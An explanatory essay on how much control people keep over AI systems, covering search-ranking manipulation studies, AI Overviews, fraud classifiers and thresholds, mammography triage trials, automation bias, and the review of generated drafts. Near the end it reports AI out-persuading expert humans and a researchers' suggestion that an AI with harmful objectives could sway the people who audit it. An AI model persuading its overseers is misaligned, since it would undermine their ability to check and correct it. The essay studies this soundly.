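People mostly click on the top results. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, the first result got 32.5% and the second 17.6%. These shares alone don't prove that order matters, because a good search engine puts the best result first. But the last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page, though they were adjacent in the ranking, which is stronger evidence that placement affects clicks.

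These figures appear in a 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. They also tested whether ranking changes people's minds. In each of three laboratory experiments in San Diego, 102 people read short biographies of the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results, and said again how they would vote. For one group, the pages that favoured Julia Gillard came first, for another those that favoured Tony Abbott, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither.

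Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% in the three experiments. Epstein and Robertson repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans and found a rise of 37.1%. They also ran a version in India during the 2014 election, with 2,150 undecided voters and three real candidates, and found a rise of 10.6%.

These percentages are relative increases, which sound larger than the changes in vote share. If 50 of 100 people favour a candidate before the search and 69 do afterwards, the relative increase is 38%, but the candidate has gained 19 percentage points. Epstein and Li later used the same design to study opinions on topics other than elections, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong views. The table converts the published counts into shares of the people who saw biased rankings.

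| Experiment | Favoured side before the search | After the search | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, San Diego (three experiments) | 46%, 44%, 44% | 68%, 72%, 60% | 48.4%, 63.3%, 36.7% |
| Australian election, online | 50% | 69% | 37.1% |
| Indian election | 34% | 37% | 10.6% |
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 50% | 63% | 25.0% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 48% | 62% | 30.9% |
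| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 54% | 63% | 17.8% |

The Indian result is probably the best guide to a real election, because the voters knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign. A gain of three to four points among undecided voters is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, but could still decide a close race. To estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the relative increase. If 80% are online, 10% of those are undecided and the increase is 25%, the margin is 2% of the vote. With the Indian figure of 10.6%, it falls to about 0.8%. Both estimates hold only if every undecided voter online sees rankings biased the same way and the effect lasts until polling day.

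About a quarter of the people who saw biased rankings in the first San Diego experiment noticed the bias, as did between 29% and 50% in each of Epstein and Li's experiments. To disguise the bias in the third San Diego experiment, the researchers moved one page that favoured the other candidate into third place, and nobody showed any awareness of the bias. They may have missed some people who noticed, since they asked participants only whether anything about the results had bothered them. In the online version, the 120 people who showed awareness shifted slightly more towards the favoured candidate than the rest did, perhaps because they took a high ranking as a sign of merit.

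Explicit warnings work better than people's own suspicions. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using Britain's 2015 election. Without a warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner naming the favoured candidate cut the rise to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages for each candidate prevented the effect. Epstein and Li concede that alternating would make most search results worthless, but suggest elections might be an exception.

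These experiments have limits that make their results hard to generalise. A real results page would rarely put every page for one side above every page for the other. In the 2017 experiment, participants also couldn't change the query, a searcher's main means of control. The researchers measured opinions immediately after one search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary. However, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes a newer experiment in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content had an additive effect.

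Most of this evidence also comes from one laboratory, although the 2017 paper had co-authors at Northeastern University. The participants in *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), by contrast, already had firm opinions. They saw the same 40 results in balanced or biased orders. Those with biased rankings tended to read more material that opposed their views and to interact less with the page, and 19% of users abandoned the search. Ranking seems most likely to persuade people who haven't made up their minds.

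None of the experiments shows that a company has manipulated an election. According to Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas*, Epstein admits there is no evidence that any search company has tried to do so, and a Google executive said that the company had "never ever re-ranked search results on any topic" to manipulate opinion. But a ranking can favour one side without anyone intending it, for example because more websites support that side.

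### When a generated answer comes first

In 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of many results pages. Google doesn't publish the criteria for when an Overview appears. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes them as close to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and a model writes an answer from them. The person still words the query, but the model does some of the reading and judging that the person would otherwise do.

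Browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025 suggests that people often stop at the AI-generated answer. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports the results, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% without.

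Overviews appear more often for some searches, such as questions, which might explain some of the gap. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences remained after controlling for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

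A randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen gives stronger evidence that Overviews cause the drop in clicks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, they recruited 1,065 US Chrome users in early 2026 and gave them a browser extension that hid Overviews from one randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who didn't. Overviews also raised the share of searches without any click from 54% to 72%. Overviews lower down the page had no effect on clicks.

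Google has argued that Overviews mainly remove clicks on pages that people would have left at once. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that a revised version of the paper found no measurable difference in how long people stayed on sites or how often they returned to the search. The paper is still a draft and hasn't been peer reviewed. Google says its newer figures show that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, didn't find a higher rate for most of the sites he checked, though he cautions that they aren't a fair sample. Neither comparison measures how many clicks a site would have received without the Overviews.

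The effect on users is less clear. People in the experiment rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it almost the same with and without Overviews. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) cites this as evidence that Overviews take traffic from publishers and give users nothing in return. But the ratings weren't worse either, and satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, since someone who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

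The order of the list may also matter less when a model reads the documents and generates an answer. *CITECHOICE* (2026) examines which documents models cite when they search. The citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from the first-ranked document to the fifth. But when the researchers moved a document above its competitor and reran the searches, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the change was zero. The comparisons involved different sets of searches, but they suggest that models cite top documents largely for reasons other than their position.

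If the shop added a summary above its search results, the employee might read only "Ask for a photo within 30 days." That summary would combine policies A and B into a deadline that appears in neither. The employee would see the mistake by opening both policies, but wouldn't find policy C if the search had missed it. The shop could make checking easier by showing the exact sentences behind the summary and a link to the full list of policies.

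## Classification, where the system labels and people set the rule

Before the shop pays for the broken vase, it might want to know whether the claim is honest. A classifier can estimate this for every request.

### From a case to a score to a label

A classifier describes each case with numbers and combines them into a score. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

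score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the case, and each w is a weight. Suppose the shop's classifier uses z = −4 + x₁ + 1.5x₂, where x₁ is the number of refunds the customer claimed in the past year, and x₂ is 1 if the customer sent no photo and 0 otherwise. A customer with a photo and no earlier refunds has a z of −4 and a score of about 0.02. A customer with three earlier refunds and no photo has a z of 0.5 and a score of about 0.62.

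Developers rarely choose the weights by hand. They collect past requests that people have labelled fraudulent or honest, and software adjusts the weights until the scores match those labels as closely as possible. Programs that analyze medical scans usually rely on neural networks, which have far more weights and take the scan's pixels as input, but they also produce a score.

A threshold turns the score into a label. If the shop sets it at 0.5, the software flags the customer with three earlier refunds as a suspected fraudster. The shop can change the threshold in a minute without retraining the classifier.

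A score is not necessarily a probability. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns trainees that an output of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. It would only if the classifier were calibrated, so that about 87% of cases with that score turned out to be cancer. A classifier can rank cases in nearly the right order without being calibrated. Its scores may then be good enough for choosing which requests to check first, but they will mislead an employee who reads 0.62 as a 62% chance of fraud.

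### Who pays for the errors

Recall is the share of fraudulent requests that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent. Medical researchers usually call recall "sensitivity", and they report "specificity", which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

Of the shop's 10,000 requests a month, 400 are fraudulent and 9,600 are honest. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 360 of the frauds and 480 honest customers. Its precision is 360 / 840, or about 43%, so most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. This happens because honest customers outnumber fraudsters 24 to 1, and 5% of a large group can be more than 90% of a small one. In general,

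precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of all requests that are fraudulent. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent, the same classifier would have a precision of about 15%.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. This classifier labels 94.8% of requests correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would label 96% correctly.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The table adds invented rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

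| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Frauds missed | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 12 | 1,440 | 21% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 40 | 480 | 43% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 120 | 96 | 74% |

The shop loses money when the system misses a fraud. When the system flags an honest customer by mistake, the customer waits longer if an employee checks the request and loses the refund if nobody does. The shop therefore chooses how to divide the harm from errors between itself and people who have no say in the choice and probably don't know that it exists.

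### Advice, triage and automatic outcomes

The shop can use the label in three ways. One is to treat it as advice. Employees then see all 10,000 requests with a score beside each and decide every case. This leaves the most control with people but saves little work.

With triage, the label determines which cases a person sees. Employees review the 840 flagged requests, and the software pays the other 9,160. An honest customer whose request is flagged still gets a human decision before losing any money, but nobody reviews the 40 fraudulent requests that the software missed.

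If the outcome is automatic, the software refuses all 840 flagged requests, and 480 honest customers lose their refunds unless they complain.

The best threshold depends on whether employees review flagged requests or the system refuses them automatically. Suppose each refund is worth $60, and a review takes $5 of an employee's time and is always correct. Under triage, missed frauds and reviews cost $6,600 a month at the middle threshold, compared with $9,860 at the low one and $9,080 at the high one. If refusals are automatic, errors cost the shop and its honest customers $31,200 at the middle threshold but only $12,960 at the high one. So a shop that stopped reviewing flagged requests but kept its old threshold would do a lot of unnecessary harm, and it might not notice because most of the cost would fall on customers.

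Breast screening uses versions of several of these arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without seeing the software's result. If the software's score exceeded a set level, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the two had flagged it, and the software's label could never remove a human review.

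The outcome was closer to automatic in the ScreenTrustMRI trial. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers invited women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly chose which of those who agreed would get an extra MRI scan. A woman just below the cut-off could not get that scan through the trial, whatever a radiologist might have thought of her case.

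The boundaries between levels can blur in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme spent less time on scans the software had tagged as normal, even though the tag was formally only advice. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those scans.

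### Control over the rule

As people review fewer individual cases, more of their control lies in choosing the labels, the data and the threshold. These choices are easy to overlook because developers and managers often make them long before a customer asks for a refund.

Someone has to decide what counts as fraud. If employees used to mark every claim without a photo as fraudulent, the classifier will learn to treat a missing photo as a sign of fraud, and it will score well when the shop tests it against the same records. Changing the threshold can't fix this because the error is in the labels.

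The data also need attention after the system goes into use. Once the software refuses requests automatically, the shop no longer finds out which of the refused customers were honest. If it trains the next version on those refusals, it treats suspected fraud as proven. Pesapane adds that the same model can perform differently on a new population, and that its accuracy can decline without any obvious sign. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

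The shop could do something similar by having employees investigate a random sample of requests. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since a sample of 100 flagged requests would include about 43 frauds. Recall is much harder to estimate because only 40 of the 9,160 unflagged requests are fraudulent. A sample of 500 of them would contain about two frauds, and by chance it might contain none.

A manager who lowers the threshold from high to middle adds 384 honest customers to the flagged group every month, while an employee who misjudges one request affects one customer. It makes sense to give the threshold change its own review, even though it may involve editing a single number.

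### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial gives the strongest evidence on triage. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, but radiologists are in short supply. According to Lund University, the software in the trial gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. High-risk scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one, so a radiologist still read every scan.

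Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis in which the AI-supported group had a 29% higher detection rate and 44% less reading work for radiologists, with no significant rise in false positives.

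Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If the software were causing radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, this number should rise. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in the latest follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

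| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers in the AI-supported group, a sensitivity of 80.5%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

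The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than it might appear from the table. The researchers aimed to show that AI support wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a substantial reduction, no change or a modest increase.

Precision was low in both groups because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. In the interim analysis, radiologists called back 22 women per 1,000 with AI support and 20 without, which implies that only about a quarter of those women had cancer and the rest had further tests that found none. Screening programmes accept these false alarms because the label leads to another examination, not straight to treatment.

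MASAI is good evidence that a score can safely reduce the number of human readers, at least with this software in this programme. It can't separate the benefit of triage from that of the marks on the scans, because the AI-supported group had both. It also measured the average result, which could improve even if the software made radiologists worse on the cases it got wrong.

### When people follow a wrong label

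Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

Automation bias can affect even experienced specialists. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader found about ten of those cancers (71%) when working alone but only five or six (39%) with the software. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these scans slightly less often when using the software.

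The readers sometimes overruled the software. In 14 other cases, it marked something suspicious in a healthy woman's scan, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. They seem to have been better at rejecting false alarms than at noticing when the software had missed something. If that holds more widely, a low fraud score could be more misleading than a high one, because the employee has nothing specific to check.

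This was a small pilot with one company's software. The readers had little experience of using AI, and all of them read the cases without it first. The researchers chose many cases that the software got wrong, so we can infer little about ordinary screening from the size of the drop. The result is compatible with MASAI, since software can help readers overall and still make them less accurate on the cancers it misses.

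Taib and colleagues concluded that thresholds should account for this effect. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they want developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers without adding marks. Cases with four or more marks took readers 34 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Lowering a threshold normally adds marks, so meeting both aims would probably require a better classifier.

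Unlike the mammography study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a remedy, and a very simple one. In the first experiment, 175 university students pretended to be doctors and diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI label accompanied 60 of the pictures and was wrong on ten, all with 40% dark cells.

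One group learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. On the ten pictures with wrong labels, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time. On the mirror-image pictures, which had 60% dark cells and correct labels, all three groups made errors only 5% to 7% of the time. The wrong labels therefore caused most of the mistakes, and a single sentence about errors seems to have prevented many of them.

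The evidence that the exact wording matters is weak. Results for "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly, and "20% wrong" was significantly better than no information only in the last five of the ten pictures. But a second experiment found that a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. Noticing the errors wasn't enough. Students given no information later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, not far from the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong labels most often.

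In the third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. This weakens the hope that a warning will make human oversight reliable, as laws such as the EU's AI Act require in high-impact areas. The task was easy without help, so the result doesn't mean that AI labels are harmful in general, but it does suggest that adding a classifier to a job people already do well can make the results worse.

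The effort of disagreeing also affects what people accept. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

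Doctors may need help with the particular case as well as general training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course still reasoned worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 72 physicians the chatbot's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They based the ratings on the judgements of three other models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The paper is a preprint, and it tested advice from a chatbot, not a classifier, so the method would need testing on fraud scores.

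People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An employee who ignores every fraud score avoids automation bias, but the shop then gets no benefit from the classifier.

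The shop's manager could truthfully tell employees that the classifier is about 95% accurate, or that 57% of the customers it flags are honest. The second figure is more useful to someone reviewing a flagged request, and Vicente and Matute's results suggest that it would make employees more careful. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own view before they look at the AI's output. Employees could do the same by reading the request before opening the score. None of these experiments tested that advice, and following it would take more time, but the shop could start with the largest refunds.

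## Generation, where the system drafts and a person checks

Once the shop decides to pay for the broken vase, a language model can draft the reply to the customer in seconds, and an employee can read, correct and send it.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

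P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Suppose a draft begins "We are sorry that your vase arrived", and the model gives "broken" a probability of 0.7, "damaged" 0.2 and "late" 0.1. If a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after "broken", the probability that the draft continues with "broken." is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

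The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the text. This procedure is called sampling, and it can produce different replies to the same request. Developers can make the draws more predictable by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "broken" rises to about 0.91 and "late" falls to about 0.02. A lower temperature doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the most likely token may be wrong. An early mistake can also affect the text that follows. If the software draws "late", the rest of the reply will probably include an apology for a delay that never happened.

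Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A model with only this training might respond to a complaint by continuing the complaint. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. After that, an instruction such as "Reply politely and follow the policy below" changes the probabilities of the text that follows. The instruction is still only part of the input, so telling the model never to promise a refund makes such promises less likely, but nothing in the sampling procedure prevents one.

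### Why nobody can list the errors in advance

The shop's fraud classifier has two labels, so it can make only two kinds of mistake. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are far too many to list. A draft might give the wrong deadline, offer a replacement that the shop doesn't sell, or leave out the sentence the customer needed. The shop can write software to block mistakes it anticipates, such as a refund larger than the order, but it can't anticipate them all.

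Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models which predict text well should hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. They also point out that any model which gives every string a positive probability must sometimes produce falsehoods, though these could be too rare to matter much.

A developer could avoid the problem by restricting what the model can write. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. As a less extreme option, the shop could let the software pick one of 20 approved letters. Its only possible mistake would then be picking the wrong letter, but it would have become a classifier with 20 labels.

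*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a framework that attributes hallucination to a model's inability to tell which plausible outputs are valid and which are errors. An employee who approves or rejects drafts faces the same classification problem, and she will sometimes pass a bad draft or reject a good one.

### What the person controls

At this level, the person asks for the text, checks it, edits it and decides whether to use it. The system affects the world only through people, which is part of the appeal of proposals to keep advanced AI non-agentic. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained cases a model had invented. The lawyers believed the citations, but they could have prevented the harm by looking up the cases.

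When the system drafts a reply, the employee gives up many small decisions, such as which facts to mention and in what order. She can take any of them back by editing, but only if she notices what needs changing.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, to study how people divide this work with a chatbot. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products. In 72% of the conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. In 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. That share was much higher for making presentations (58.7%) and converting documents (53.3%) than for personal medical guidance (4.9%).

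A language model read each Claude.ai conversation and assigned the labels. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool and gave the researchers only grouped results, so they couldn't check any labels against the conversations. The researchers had tested their labelling instructions on ten conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the model agreed with their own labels 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until it agreed on all the sampled conversations. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to improve them. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would rule out only error rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

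The definition is a bigger problem, because the model was instructed to choose "human leads" if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A conversation could count as human-led even if someone answered three questions from the chatbot and then sent its letter unread. The 72% figure is better evidence that people help produce the text than that they control what happens to it.

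Another measure, closer to checking, is whether people change the output. Shao and colleagues found that people used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. The true figures are probably lower, because people may also edit a draft after leaving the website. But people reworked the output less often on high-stakes tasks (52%) than on tasks one tier below (60%), and more often asked for explanations instead. The researchers worry that this shift could weaken oversight where it matters most. It could also mean that people want to understand important advice before they rely on it.

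### More drafts than people can check

The shop needs 10,000 replies a month. Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and an employee who spends two minutes on a draft catches 70% of such errors. The review takes about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Employees catch 140 of the 200 errors, and 60 customers get a wrong reply.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of how review time affects these numbers. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. If a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding an error in two minutes, κ is about 1.66 minutes.

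| Review time per draft | Hours a month | Errors caught | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 167 | 45% | 110 |
| 2 minutes | 333 | 70% | 60 |
| 4 minutes | 667 | 91% | 18 |

The best review time depends on c, the minutes of work a wrong reply causes after it is sent, and R, the minutes needed to correct it beforehand. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who minimises total work misses errors in a share κ/(c − R) of all drafts. For the shop, two minutes is the best review time if c − R is about 277 minutes, or a little over four and a half hours.

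That formula doesn't include the language model's error rate, so if a better model made errors in only 1% of drafts, the best review time would fall to about 51 seconds and 60 wrong replies would still go out. The shop would save about 190 hours a month, but its customers would be no better off. They would benefit if employees kept spending two minutes on each draft, or if the error rate fell below 0.6%, at which point checking would no longer be worthwhile. The shop could also make errors quicker to find, for example by displaying the relevant policy beside each draft.

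Overconfidence does more damage, because employees who believed that only 0.2% of drafts were wrong would stop checking and send all 200 wrong replies. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, and the exact formulas depend on assumptions such as at most one important error per draft. But the general result, that overconfidence leads to less checking and no fewer missed errors, holds for any relationship between checking time and error detection.

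According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. At that pace, the shop would need 750 hours of editing a month. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers a task closer to the shop's, replying to patients' messages. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts, edited nearly all of the ones they used, and didn't consistently save time.

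*For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there. A draft about the vase that asks for a photo may look reasonable to an employee who has never seen the policy on broken glass. Reviewers may therefore miss more than they realise. *One note in three* (2026) cites a preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. A vendor produced the preprint, so the gap needs independent confirmation.

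The best evidence of what happens when AI increases the number of drafts comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer using AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the goal after ten months, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

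| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. These figures imply that people reviewed more code than before, and that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The records don't show whether those reviewers read the code carefully or not at all.

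He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that much of the lost review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers replaced it adequately. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, and developers chose when to start using AI.

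Other organisations may not have seen the same decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. A manager might learn more from each contributor's review rate than from the average.

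### When the draft influences the reviewer

More reviewers won't help much if the text persuades them to approve it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) discusses "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a narrow task such as arithmetic while still doing the reasoning. An employee can surrender in this way even if the draft isn't written to persuade her.

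AI can also be very persuasive when someone tells it to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

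| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

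In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims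 that were inaccurate.

The effects faded but didn't all disappear. Among people who answered a follow-up survey in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for reviewing drafts, because an employee who believes a draft can send it within minutes, before the effect wears off.

These experiments don't show that AI drafts persuade the people who check them. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the participants were discussing politics with a stranger, not looking for mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI with harmful objectives could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Their finding about volume is the most relevant to the shop, because a long draft with eight reasons for refusing a refund takes longer to check than a short one with two and may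 convince an employee more, even if some of the eight are false. The shop could ask for short drafts that cite a policy for each claim.

### When nobody reads the output

Unlike a letter, which someone must send, code takes effect as soon as a computer runs it. Suppose an employee asks the model for a program that pays all approved refunds. If she reads the program and runs it herself, the system is still at the level of generation. If the shop's software runs it immediately, the generated text becomes an action. A mistake in a letter usually affects one customer, but one wrong line in this program could refund every customer whose request the shop had refused.

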